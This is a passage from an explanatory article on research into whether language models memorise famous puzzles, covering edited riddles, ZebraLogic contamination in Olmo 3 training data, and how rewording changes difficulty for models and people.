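| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 of 149 (58.4%) |
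| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 of 149 (54.4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 of 149 (48.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 of 149 (46.3%) |
| GPT-4o | 44 of 149 (29.5%) |

The five open models, most of them small, scored between 22.1% and 49.7%.

The fall is large, but the paper gives less evidence about its cause. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that old answers and over-elaborate reasoning dominated the errors, but none of the categories in their error counts, such as "insufficient evidence" and "unsupported assumption", shows whether a model gave the old answer. They also write that the models did significantly worse than humans, but they give no score for people solving the puzzles. The "human" figures in the paper come from people grading the models.

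For 43 of the more open-ended edits, the researchers replaced the question with a narrower one. One puzzle describes a dog that crosses a river in heavy rain without wetting its fur or using the bridge. It originally asked how the dog did it, and the new version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The answer is that the dog is bald, because the day is hot. Scores on these 43 puzzles could show whether a model fails only because the original question allows too many possible answers, but the paper doesn't report them separately. They would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers tried each rewrite on language models and revised it until the answers were no longer ambiguous.

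Individual answers are better evidence of memorisation than the totals. In one edited riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room with fire, a room with armed shooters, and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. GPT, Gemini and Claude all chose the lions, on the grounds that the animals would be dead or nearly dead. In a common version of the riddle, the lions haven't eaten for three *years*. The reference answer is the room with fire, supposedly because the fire is in a fireplace, though the clumsy wording makes this debatable. But three days without food doesn't kill a lion, so the models' explanation makes sense only if it came from the three-year version.

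### The Riddle Riddle

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) provide a better check on memory in *The Riddle Riddle*, where they measured how well each language model knew each riddle. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the horse's name. In the edited version, he rides out on Monday simply because it is the next day.

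Nine language models answered every riddle ten times. The researchers also gave 100 people six riddles each. Both groups got credit for unintended answers that made logical sense.

Fascendini and colleagues measured memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking for the rest word for word. They scored the overlap with the original text using a formula, which avoids the judgement calls in Pellegrino and Mauro's completion probe. They chose 40% after a pilot, because giving 60% often left only a stock ending such as "How is that possible?"

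| Solver | Riddles completed almost word for word | Originals correct | Edited twins correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| All nine models | | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When a model was one standard deviation better at completing a riddle, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the edited version were 0.76 times as high. For a model with a 50% chance on each, that would mean a 59% chance on the original and 43% on the edited version.

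This is convincing because the two odds moved in opposite directions. If some riddles were just clearer than others, or some models more capable, both odds should have moved the same way. The result is still a correlation, and the best-known riddles may also have the most riddle-like phrasing, which could lead a model to give a trick answer even if it hadn't memorised that riddle.

Memorising a riddle need not lead a model to give the old answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it solved 86.0% of the edited versions. By the researchers' estimate, it searched for a trick in only 3.4% of the edited versions, compared with 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models had memorised many riddles, so the difference must lie in whether they detected that the recalled answer no longer fitted.

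The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. The remaining participants mostly had no old answer to repeat. Testing people who know the original puzzles would show whether they also give the original answers to the edited versions.

### Does longer reasoning help?

All nine models answered the riddles without their reasoning modes. In PHANTOM RECALL, o3 solved 48 edited puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed, which suggests that reasoning helps a lot. But o3 and GPT-4o are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

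Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same model, and often found that it lowered scores. On 80 puzzles edited to be trivial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73.3% to 52.8% with reasoning on, and Qwen3-32B fell from 67.7% to 37.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The 80 puzzles are variations on only ten ideas, so a few awkward ideas could have a large effect on the results.

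Qwen3-32B's reasoning seems to have started from the edited conditions and later dropped them. A second language model judged that the early part of the reasoning reflected the puzzle's actual conditions in 96% of attempts, though this test was lenient and accepted any overlap with the reference solution. Still, one example fits the pattern well. A puzzle described a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile", and a reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile, which turned the puzzle back into the familiar Fibonacci problem about multiplying rabbits.

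### Could the edit be a typing error?

A reader who sees a famous puzzle with one odd detail may reasonably suspect a mistake. In one well-known puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the probability that two of them collide head-on is 3/4, because only two of the eight combinations avoid a collision. In the PHANTOM RECALL version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the reference answer is zero.

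GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. One of them explained that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". This correction is sensible, since nobody can pick at random from one option, and is hard to call a failure of reasoning. The other two made the same correction without mentioning it, so a user who meant the odd wording would have had no warning.

The objection that models read the edits as mistakes doesn't cover every case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the 300 kg limit in its calculation, so it did not treat it as a mistake. The phrase "permanently infertile" also can't plausibly be a typo.

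Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is rational when nearly every question of this form has one. They reply that the models still don't check whether the content requires a trick. That seems right for a model that repeats the old answer without comment, but it doesn't fit one that notices the odd detail and dismisses it as an error. That model has checked the content but gives too much weight to how common the original puzzle is.

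If models fail because they take the edits for typing errors, telling them that the text has no mistakes should help. Jang and colleagues tried three versions of this hint with Qwen3-32B on two sets of competition maths problems with added conditions. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7% on one set, and from 30.6% to between 32.0% and 40.5% on the other. Without the added conditions, it was 72.8% and 85.5% respectively. Suspected typing errors therefore explain at most part of the failure.

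Some of the remaining gap may come from errors in the test. Two of the six sample maths problems in the paper have wrong reference answers. In one, the reference solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 are 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answered 3 would have been marked wrong.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found a similarly modest effect with the puzzles themselves. Their prompt banning memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations that the text didn't state raised the five open models' scores by 5 to 10 points.

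### From riddles to schedules

Fascendini and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend beyond riddles. There is good reason to doubt that they do, because a riddle has one answer to memorise, whereas car sequencing and Sudoku problems usually come with new data. The closest parallel so far is that GPT-4o tended to apply the usual colouring rule when the text reversed it.

River-crossing puzzles have rules that a constraint model can express. *GIM* (2026) includes a version of the puzzle about a farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage that adds weight limits and a dove that provides lift. The classic puzzle takes seven crossings, but this version takes three. This is a better test than a trivial edit, because a language model has to find a new plan and can't succeed just by reading the question literally.

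The same puzzle could also test modelling. Suppose the boat still holds the farmer and one item, but the text explains that the wolf, the goat and the cabbage travel in closed crates, so nothing can be eaten. This change is too explicit to be mistaken for a typing error, and it means the farmer needs only five crossings. A program that still included the rule about what can be left together would return seven, and the unwanted constraint would be visible in its code.

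## Zebra puzzles found in training data

The completion probe and the edited riddles detect memorisation only from a language model's output. A more direct method is to search the model's training data for the test problems. Outsiders can rarely do this, but the Allen Institute for AI has published the training data of Olmo 3, its family of language models. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched this data for problems from four public tests. They found about half of the problems in one test, a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic, word for word.

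### Three houses and six clues

In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out who has what, usually in a row of houses. *MultiZebraLogic* (Bruun and Smart, 2025) traces the genre to a 1962 puzzle that asked who owned the zebra.

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give an example with three houses. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in one each. One drinks milk, one water and one tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. The six clues appear as comments in this constraint model:

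```
include "globals.mzn";
var 1..3: eric;   var 1..3: peter;  var 1..3: arnold;
var 1..3: milk;   var 1..3: water;  var 1..3: tea;
var 1..3: photo;  var 1..3: cook;   var 1..3: garden;
constraint all_different([eric, peter, arnold]);
constraint all_different([milk, water, tea]);
constraint all_different([photo, cook, garden]);
constraint arnold != 1;      % Arnold is not in house 1
constraint milk = eric;      % Eric drinks milk
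constraint photo != 1;       % the photographer is not in house 1
constraint cook + 1 = milk;  % the cook is directly left of the milk drinker
constraint water = arnold;   % Arnold drinks water
constraint milk != 2;        % the milk drinker is not in house 2
solve satisfy;
```

Each variable stands for a house number, counting from the left. The cook is to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker can't be in house 1, and the last clue rules out house 2. So Eric is in house 3 and drinks milk, and the cook is in house 2. Arnold can't be in house 1 or 3, so he is the cook and drinks water. Peter is in house 1 and drinks tea. The photographer isn't in house 1, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

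Each category can be arranged in six ways, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible grids, and only this one satisfies every clue. A retelling can easily make the solution no longer unique. If "directly left of" became "next to", three grids would fit.

ZebraLogic has 1,000 zebra puzzles in 25 sizes, from two houses with two categories to six houses with six categories. The largest have about 1.4 × 10^17 possible grids. To make each puzzle, a program fills in a random grid, lists all the clues that are true of it, and then removes clues while a solver checks that only one solution remains. The clues follow fixed sentence patterns, so the puzzles are worded similarly.

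Lin and colleagues wanted a test with little risk of leaked answers, and generating the puzzles randomly ensured that they were new at the time. But the test set is a fixed file that has been online ever since.

The early scores suggest that models were not reciting memorised answers. OpenAI's o1 solved 97.2% of the puzzles in the smallest of four size groups and 42.5% in the largest. Even the largest puzzle's answer has only 36 entries, so a model that had memorised the answers should have done almost as well on large puzzles as on small ones.

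### Word-for-word copies

Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version in this study, was first pretrained on a huge collection of text. It was then trained on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data from the three later stages.

The researchers used another language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. For each ZebraLogic puzzle, they examined the ten closest matches. The reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, and at least 70% of those with grids of 4×4 or larger, along with their solutions. The Olmo team has since corrected the data.

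It isn't clear how the puzzles got there. *Olmo 3* (2025), the team's technical report, lists no source of zebra puzzles among its reinforcement learning data. It does mention that the team tried rewarding correct puzzle solutions and did not find this useful. The puzzles may be left over from that experiment, but this is a guess. An ordinary text-matching filter should have caught exact copies, so the team probably didn't run one on these puzzles, or ran it before they were added.

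The copies may have had less effect than one would expect from the 49.5% figure. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several attempts, a program compares them with the stored solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model doesn't see the solution itself. Olmo 3 Instruct scored 32.9% on ZebraLogic after this stage, but it would have scored at least 50% if it had memorised the answers to half the test.

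The Olmo team's method also skips any problem on which every attempt gets the same reward. Copies were most common among the larger puzzles. The model would often have failed every attempt at one of these, and it learned nothing from the puzzles that were skipped.

Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably explain the rise from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. They attribute the earlier rise, from 18% to 28.4%, to better general reasoning, because they found no copies in the data for that stage. Little besides the timing supports either explanation. The reinforcement learning stage also included tens of thousands of maths and programming problems, which could have improved the model's logic too. Repeating that stage without the puzzles would show how much they contributed.

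*The Contamination Paradox* similarly reports that leaked test problems in pretraining data can raise scores a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the developer trains the model. Researchers who find a copy of a test problem in training data therefore still have to measure its effect on scores. There is also no reason to think that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since other developers may have made the same mistake in data that outsiders can't search.

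### Retellings that filters miss

Developers usually look for leaked test problems by matching runs of words. They remove a training text if it shares, say, 13 consecutive words with a test problem. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model releases and found that nearly all the disclosed methods compared only the wording. Where developers gave a run length, it was between 10 and 20. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned comparing meaning, and it gave no details.

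Filters that look for long runs of shared words miss semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same logical problem as a test item in different words. For example, "The person who likes milk is Eric" and "Eric drinks milk" share no long run of words, so a whole puzzle reworded in this way would pass the filter.

The researchers found few semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles, which makes sense because the grids are randomly generated. They found far more for two programming tests, MBPP (short Python tasks for beginners) and CodeForces (competition problems). Every MBPP task in their search and about 78% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate in the Olmo 3 data. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates.

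These figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate, which a language model applied. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts posed different problems that the same algorithm solves. Many of these pairs are unintentional context swaps.

In one MBPP pair, the test task is to find the largest margin by which 0s outnumber 1s in any part of a string of 0s and 1s. The task in the training text is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the tasks are the same. For example, 10010 becomes −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, and the answer is 2. But a programmer has to think of that conversion, which is arguably the hardest part of the task, and calling the pair a duplicate treats it as trivial. A stricter definition of a duplicate would yield fewer of them, and a word filter might then catch a larger share.

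### Training on half of the test

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Instruct further on half of the ZebraLogic puzzles and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step solutions used in training. In some versions, the researchers first altered the puzzles by paraphrasing the text, shuffling the clues, or replacing whole categories and their values, such as colours with shapes (a context swap).

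The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for the ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions that served as a control.

| Extra training | Half used in training | Other half | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Paraphrased and shuffled | 38.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
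| Categories swapped and clues shuffled | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| All three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |

Extra training on exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the puzzles used in that training and by 6.5 points on the others. The 6.5-point gain can't come from remembering answers in the extra training, because the other puzzles have different answers. Recall of particular puzzles therefore explains at most the remaining 5 points. Even that is uncertain, because a 5-point gap between two sets of 500 puzzles could be chance, and the paper gives no separate starting score for the half used in training.

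About half of ZebraLogic was in the reinforcement learning data, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model. The starting score of 36.9% already includes any benefit from this exposure, but the extra training could have made it easier for the model to use what it had retained. The researchers know which puzzles had copies in that data, so they could report the gain separately for those that didn't.

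The result for the paraphrases is harder to explain. They kept the names, the values and the logic, and they too came with solutions by Claude. If those solutions had taught the model a better general method for zebra puzzles, its score on the other half should have risen, as it did with exact copies, but it stayed flat. The exact copies may have mainly taught the model to handle ZebraLogic's stock phrases, which all 1,000 puzzles share. Mistakes in the paraphrases could also have spoiled the training, since a slip as small as "next to" for "directly left of" can make the solution wrong or incomplete.

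Swapping the categories didn't help either, although Spiesberger and colleagues tried it only together with shuffled clues. With all three changes, accuracy fell by almost 9 points on both halves. The researchers tentatively suggest that the training puzzles and their solutions had become too different from the test. Training on the closest non-identical texts in Olmo 3's own data lowered accuracy even more, to 22.9%.

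These results are evidence against a simple view of contamination, in which training on any retelling of a puzzle helps a model solve the original. The model was trained on disguised copies of the test puzzles and did no better on them. It is small, with 7 billion parameters, and a larger model might have recognised the puzzles.

Scores on the control, the ARC Challenge, hardly moved. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that practice helps with other problems from the same test but not with reasoning more broadly. The ARC Challenge is a poor check for broader gains, because a model could get much better at logic puzzles without learning anything useful for school science. The researchers themselves call the flat scores only weak evidence against wider transfer. Sudoku or seating-plan puzzles would have been a better control.

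### Practice without remembered answers

Retellings worked much better for murder mysteries. MuSR, another test in the study, has long stories in which the solver must decide which of two suspects is guilty. A program builds each story from a tree of facts and inferences, so the researchers could generate a new story from the same tree, or change some facts about the innocent suspect while keeping the answer.

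In their most realistic experiment, they trained three language models on 10,000 ordinary examples each. In a second version they replaced 500 of these with retellings of 125 mysteries, four for each, and in a third with exact copies of the same mysteries. The amount was based on how often semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks occur in the Olmo 3 data. For Qwen3.5-9B, the percentages of correct answers at the end of training were:

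| Training data | Mysteries used in training | Other mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| With retellings | 77.6 | 74.7 |
| With exact copies | 100.0 | 75.0 |

Training on exact copies gave the model a perfect score on the mysteries used in training and a score 25 points lower on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. With retellings, the two scores were almost equal, and both were well above the result of ordinary training. The model had become better at this kind of story, whether or not a particular mystery had been used in training.

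The retellings also improved the scores of the other two models, Olmo 3 and Qwen3-8B, by about 10 or 11 points on the other mysteries. This skill may still be quite limited, because all the stories come from one generator and a model could learn how that generator makes an innocent suspect look guilty. Guessing alone also gives 50%. Results on the control, a different collection of detective puzzles, are inconclusive. Olmo 3 stayed near chance throughout, while Qwen3-8B improved modestly.

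### What passing a context swap can show

The murder mysteries show how a model could pass a context swap without recalling a familiar text. If the training data contain many retellings of the same structure, the model can learn to handle that structure in almost any story, including a new one. It doesn't need to recall the answer, but it may be unable to reason about structures it hasn't been trained on.

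Developers now deliberately include logic puzzles in training data. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a training set with generated zebra puzzles, as well as ordering puzzles about animals, people and vehicles. *SynLogic* (2025) provides generated training problems for 35 logic tasks, including Sudoku. Developers can train a model on any number of these generated puzzles without copying test problems.

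Training data can also be made to resemble a particular test. *The Bicameral Model* (2026), which describes a small system that works with a solver, added to its puzzle generator 11 types of clue that ZebraLogic used and its earlier training data lacked. These types make up about 35% of ZebraLogic's clues. The system's score improved, but other training settings changed at the same time. Part of any such gain would come from preparing for the specific test, though this isn't contamination in the usual sense.

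Training on only one kind of puzzle can also be enough for a small network to learn to solve it, as it was with Sudoku. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) reports that a network trained from scratch solved 87.18% of Sudokus completely, with similar trends for zebra puzzles.

Bruun and Smart replaced the houses in zebra puzzles with Danish open sandwiches. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 42% of the sandwich puzzles and 33% of the house puzzles in Danish, a difference that wasn't statistically significant with 100 puzzles of each kind. They conclude that o3-mini's logical reasoning appears to generalise. The result makes it unlikely that o3-mini depended heavily on the story about houses. But OpenAI hasn't published its training data, and a model trained on thousands of generated zebra puzzles would probably do equally well with sandwiches.

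The same doubt applies to DeepSeek-R1, which solved nearly all the graph colouring problems about friends, parties and warm-up rooms. Textbooks have long presented graph colouring as a problem about maps, exam timetables or radio frequencies, so R1 may have learned from its training data to recognise the problem in different settings.

People also rely on structures they have practised. For most users, it hardly matters how a language model learned to write a correct timetable, unless the problem has an unusual structure or adds a rule to a familiar one. Passing a swap test is weak evidence that a model can handle those cases. Solving an inverted variant is somewhat better evidence, because practice with the usual rule doesn't help when the rule is reversed.

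Failing a swap is more informative about practice. A language model that solves the original problem but not a fair retelling evidently hasn't practised enough to handle the structure in any story. With an open model such as Olmo 3, researchers could also count the retellings of each problem in its training data. If the model passed swaps mainly for structures with many retellings, practice would be the likely explanation. Success on structures with hardly any retellings would be much better evidence of reasoning.

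## Wording effects that do not depend on recall

A language model that solves a famous problem but fails on a retelling may have relied on recall, or the retelling may be harder. Checking that both versions have the same solutions doesn't show which explanation is right, because two texts can describe the same structure and still differ greatly in difficulty. Psychologists found this in people decades ago.

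### Monsters and the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves three disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. Only the top disk on a peg can move, and a larger disk may not go on a smaller one. In the 1970s, the psychologists John Hayes and Herbert Simon gave people problems with the same structure, told as stories about monsters. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) gives the rules of two of these stories. In the Move story, the monsters pass globes to each other. In the Change story, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size.

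| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disks | Globes | Monsters |
| Pegs | Monsters | Globe sizes |
| Only the top disk on a peg can move | Only the largest globe a monster holds can move | If globes are the same size, only the largest monster's can change |
| No disk may go on a smaller one | No globe may go to a monster holding a larger one | No globe may become the same size as a larger monster's globe |

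The monster rules reverse the roles of large and small, but each version has the same 27 legal positions and the same moves between them. Even so, people took about twice as long to solve the Change story as the Move story. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested more versions in 1985 and found that some took up to 16 times as long as others. The hardest version took about half an hour, while the original puzzle with disks and pegs took less than two minutes.

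If some participants already knew the Tower of Hanoi, familiarity might explain a little of the 16 to 1 ratio. It can't explain the difference between the monster stories, because the researchers made up both.

Their explanation is that the harder stories overload working memory. To pass a globe in the Move story, a player compares it with the globes the other monster is holding. In the Change story, the player has to imagine the globe at its new size and then compare it with those of the larger monsters. Participants spent most of their time on slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they knew the rules well enough to plan two moves together, they finished in about a minute, whatever the story.

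Physical objects can also reduce the number of rules a player has to remember. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, point out that when disks are stacked on a peg, players don't need to be told that they can't move the ones underneath. They compare this to arithmetic, where 73 × 27 is much easier than LXXIII × XXVII.

Lewis and Spoor (1993), in *Thinking With a Mouse*, doubt that memory is the main obstacle. They argue that people struggle to picture a globe changing size because real objects don't behave like that. In their experiment, students who could change the globes on a screen solved the Change story in about half the time of those working on paper, although only six used paper. Under either explanation, the story causes the difficulty.

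Some changes of story don't make a puzzle harder. When researchers replaced the missionaries and cannibals in a well-known river-crossing puzzle with elves and men, solution times stayed about the same. That change only renames the characters, as does turning golfers into researchers. The two monster stories differ in more than names, because a monster stands for a peg in one and a disk in the other.

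People can also fail to apply a solution to a new story even when they worked it out themselves. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) reports that practice on a Move problem gave no advantage on the first attempt at a Change problem, and that the benefit appeared only on the third. A language model's failure on a retelling therefore does not by itself show that it had only remembered the original.

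### Rewriting 1,064 problems

Wording has large effects on language models too. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,064 problems from eight public tests of maths, logic and programming, each in several ways. Some rewrites broke the problem into smaller goals, some turned it into a different type of task, and others removed the story and listed the facts. The model was not given the answers and was not allowed to add, drop or change any constraint.

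Eight language models then answered every version once, with the same instructions. On the original texts, they solved between 42.5% and 63.6% of the problems. (The paper's text gives the lowest score as 43.7%, but its results table lists Llama 3.1 8B at 42.5%.) When the researchers counted a problem as solved if the model got the original or any rewrite right, the scores rose to between 80.0% and 86.4%.

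This way of counting exaggerates the benefit of rewriting because every extra version is another chance to succeed. Suppose a model guesses at random on a question with two possible answers. Its chance of being right is 50% with one version, but its chance of being right at least once in six versions is 98%, even though the wording has no effect. A user who doesn't know the answer also can't tell which version to trust.

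Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model:

| What counts as solving the problem | Solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt at the original | 43.7% |
| Any of three attempts at the original | 50.3% |
| Any of six attempts at the original | 54.8% |
| The original or any of five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original or any of the stored rewrites | 76.0% |

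Six attempts at the same text gained 11 points, so extra chances explain about a third of the 32-point gain from the rewrites. Free paraphrases, which followed none of the three strategies, explain about half of it. The other 16 points probably come from the strategies themselves.

Part of that benefit may come from the rewriter starting to solve the problem, for example by listing the right smaller goals. Some rewrites may also have clarified an ambiguous task. In one programming problem, the task was to add a tuple (a fixed sequence of values) to a list. GPT-4o mini changed the existing list and failed the test. When the rewritten question was what the list should look like afterwards, the model returned a new list and passed. The original instruction allows either reading, much as "different knapsacks" did in the retelling of car sequencing.

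A more realistic test is to choose the wording before seeing the result. The researchers used the first set of problems to derive a rule for matching rewrites to types of problem, then tested it on another 1,064 problems. The rule applied to 18.7% of these. Rewriting them raised accuracy on them by 11.0 points on average and increased the overall score from 61.7% to 63.8%. Much of the gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, which improved by 31.2 points on the rewritten problems, while the other seven models improved by about 8 points on average. When GPT-4o chose the rewrites without the rule, accuracy on the problems it rewrote fell by 5.6 points.

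The losses matter most for studies of recall. Turning a problem into a different type of task lowered accuracy by 24.6 points on search problems and 23.6 points on classification problems, even with the best rewrite of that kind. These losses are about as large as the loss from Pellegrino and Mauro's context swap.

Recall could have contributed to the losses, because all eight tests are public and the models may have known the original wording. But the same kind of rewrite raised accuracy by 33.6 points on planning problems, such as scheduling under constraints. That figure covers only 46 problems and again counts the best rewrite. Still, if losing the familiar wording were the main cause of the losses, rewriting should have lowered accuracy on the planning problems too.

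### Famous and obscure problems

To isolate recall, researchers could take famous and obscure problems of equal difficulty and test each in its original form and in a retelling. The results might look like this invented example:

| Problems | Original | Retold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Obscure | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

Retelling lowers scores by 10 points even on the obscure problems, which suggests that the new texts are somewhat harder. Scores on the famous problems fall by another 20 points, which is tied to the problems' fame. Without the obscure problems for comparison, the full 30-point drop would have been attributed to recall.

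The equal scores on the retold problems are evidence that the two groups are about equally difficult. Researchers could match the groups by the number and kinds of constraints in the problems, or ask experienced modellers to rate their difficulty. They can't match them by the language model's scores on the originals, because recall may have raised those scores.

A constraint solver should first confirm on a small instance that both versions have matching solutions. This check would catch a missing constraint only if the person writing the constraint models takes each text literally, without filling gaps from memory. Several people should therefore write the models independently, preferably without knowing which problem the text is based on.

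Each problem also needs several retellings, because results can vary widely between stories, as they did for the monsters and for GPT-4o's graph colouring programs. Repeated runs would show how much of a difference is due to chance. The settings have to stay the same throughout, because they can matter more than the wording. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and summarised its older history instead of deleting it. The games were the same, so recall of them can't explain the improvement.

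Repeating the runs doesn't make up for having too few problems. With 100 problems in each group and one run of each version, a measured effect of 20 points could plausibly reflect a true effect of about 3 to 37 points. With eleven problems per group, as in the Pellegrino and Mauro study, the same measured effect would be indistinguishable from zero. CSPLib is too small to supply enough problems, so researchers would have to look elsewhere or write new ones. Hypergraph colouring would suit the obscure group, because Voboril and colleagues knew of no published constraint model for it.

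Even a well-measured effect of fame may have a cause other than recall of an answer or a formulation. Teachers and researchers have polished the descriptions of famous problems for decades, so retelling a famous problem may lose more clarity than retelling an obscure one. Editing all the originals to the same standard would reduce this difference but would also remove some of the familiar wording.

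Familiar subject matter may help as well. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models questions about the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles. They then made ten new versions of each text by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with fictitious ones, and asked the same questions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. The largest loss for any type of question was 15.7 points.

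The models rarely gave the real-world answer to a question about a fictitious text, so Tighidet and colleagues conclude that repeating stored answers is not the main problem. They are right about the errors, but recalled facts could still have helped the models with the real texts. The fictitious versions had few familiar names left to trigger the old answer, so its absence is weak evidence about how the models answered the originals. The loss in performance may also come from the difficulty of tracking invented names, as it probably did when Le and colleagues renamed the variables in Python programs.

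### Muddy children and gymnasts

Nobody seems to have run the full comparison of famous and obscure constraint problems. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) comes closest. It varied the familiarity of the story and the difficulty of the inference separately, using puzzles about what people can work out from each other's knowledge.

The muddy children puzzle is the best known of these. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. The father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows their own state. If there are two children and one sees a clean forehead, she knows at once that she is muddy. The other sees mud and can't be sure, but learns from her answer that he is clean.

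The researchers also used two other classic stories, about wise men with coloured hats and islanders with blue eyes, and wrote four new ones. In one of these, gymnasts know who else has reached the final but not whether they have. A program filled all seven stories with the same numbers and observations, so their equivalence didn't depend on someone retelling the puzzle carefully.

In the easier puzzles, everyone sees everyone else, and a short formula gives the round in which each person learns the answer. The formula doesn't work for the harder puzzles, where each person sees only a random selection of the others.

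A small example shows the extra reasoning involved. Suppose at least two of three children are muddy. You can see only Ben, who is muddy, so you can't tell whether you are too. Clara can see both of you and says she doesn't know whether she is muddy. You must therefore be muddy, because if you were clean, she would have seen only one muddy child and known that she was muddy too.

The harder puzzles in the study involved ten people, at least eight of whom had the relevant status, and took three rounds. A solver program checked every answer by eliminating possibilities. The table gives F1 scores for the four main language models. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance on puzzles whose answer is "yes" with performance on those whose answer is "no".

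| Language model | Easier, classic story | Easier, new story | Harder, classic story | Harder, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

On the easier puzzles, changing the story made almost no difference, so these models didn't need familiar details such as mud, hats or blue eyes. Gabay and colleagues think the models recognised the familiar pattern behind the new stories. The results fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the models had worked out the answers from the text.

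On the harder puzzles, GPT-5 nano did better with the classic stories, as it would if it relied on recognising them, but GPT-5 did much better with the new ones. The researchers suggest that the classic stories may have led GPT-5 to reproduce a solution that no longer applied. GPT-4o had similar trouble with the reversed colouring rule in textbook wording. There were only three classic and four new stories, so one unusual story could strongly affect either result.

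The researchers take the sharp fall on the harder puzzles as a sign that the models rely on familiar patterns and have limited ability to reason about knowledge. But these puzzles also need more steps, and a model that understands the method could still make a mistake. Announcing that at least eight of ten people have the status leaves only 56 possible combinations, but the solver has to consider what each person would know in each of them. Testing the same models on puzzles with three or four people and partial views would help, because success there would suggest that they know the method but lose track in larger cases.

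Five other language models did so badly on the easier muddy children puzzles that the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 46%, about the same as guessing "yes" or "no" at random. The prompt asked for the answer first and the explanation afterwards, and only the first line counted. The four models in the table are reasoning models, which can think before they write that line. The others may have had to answer immediately, in which case their low scores mostly reflect the answer-first format. If so, knowing a famous puzzle helped little without time to apply it to the numbers in the prompt.

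### Problems nobody had solved

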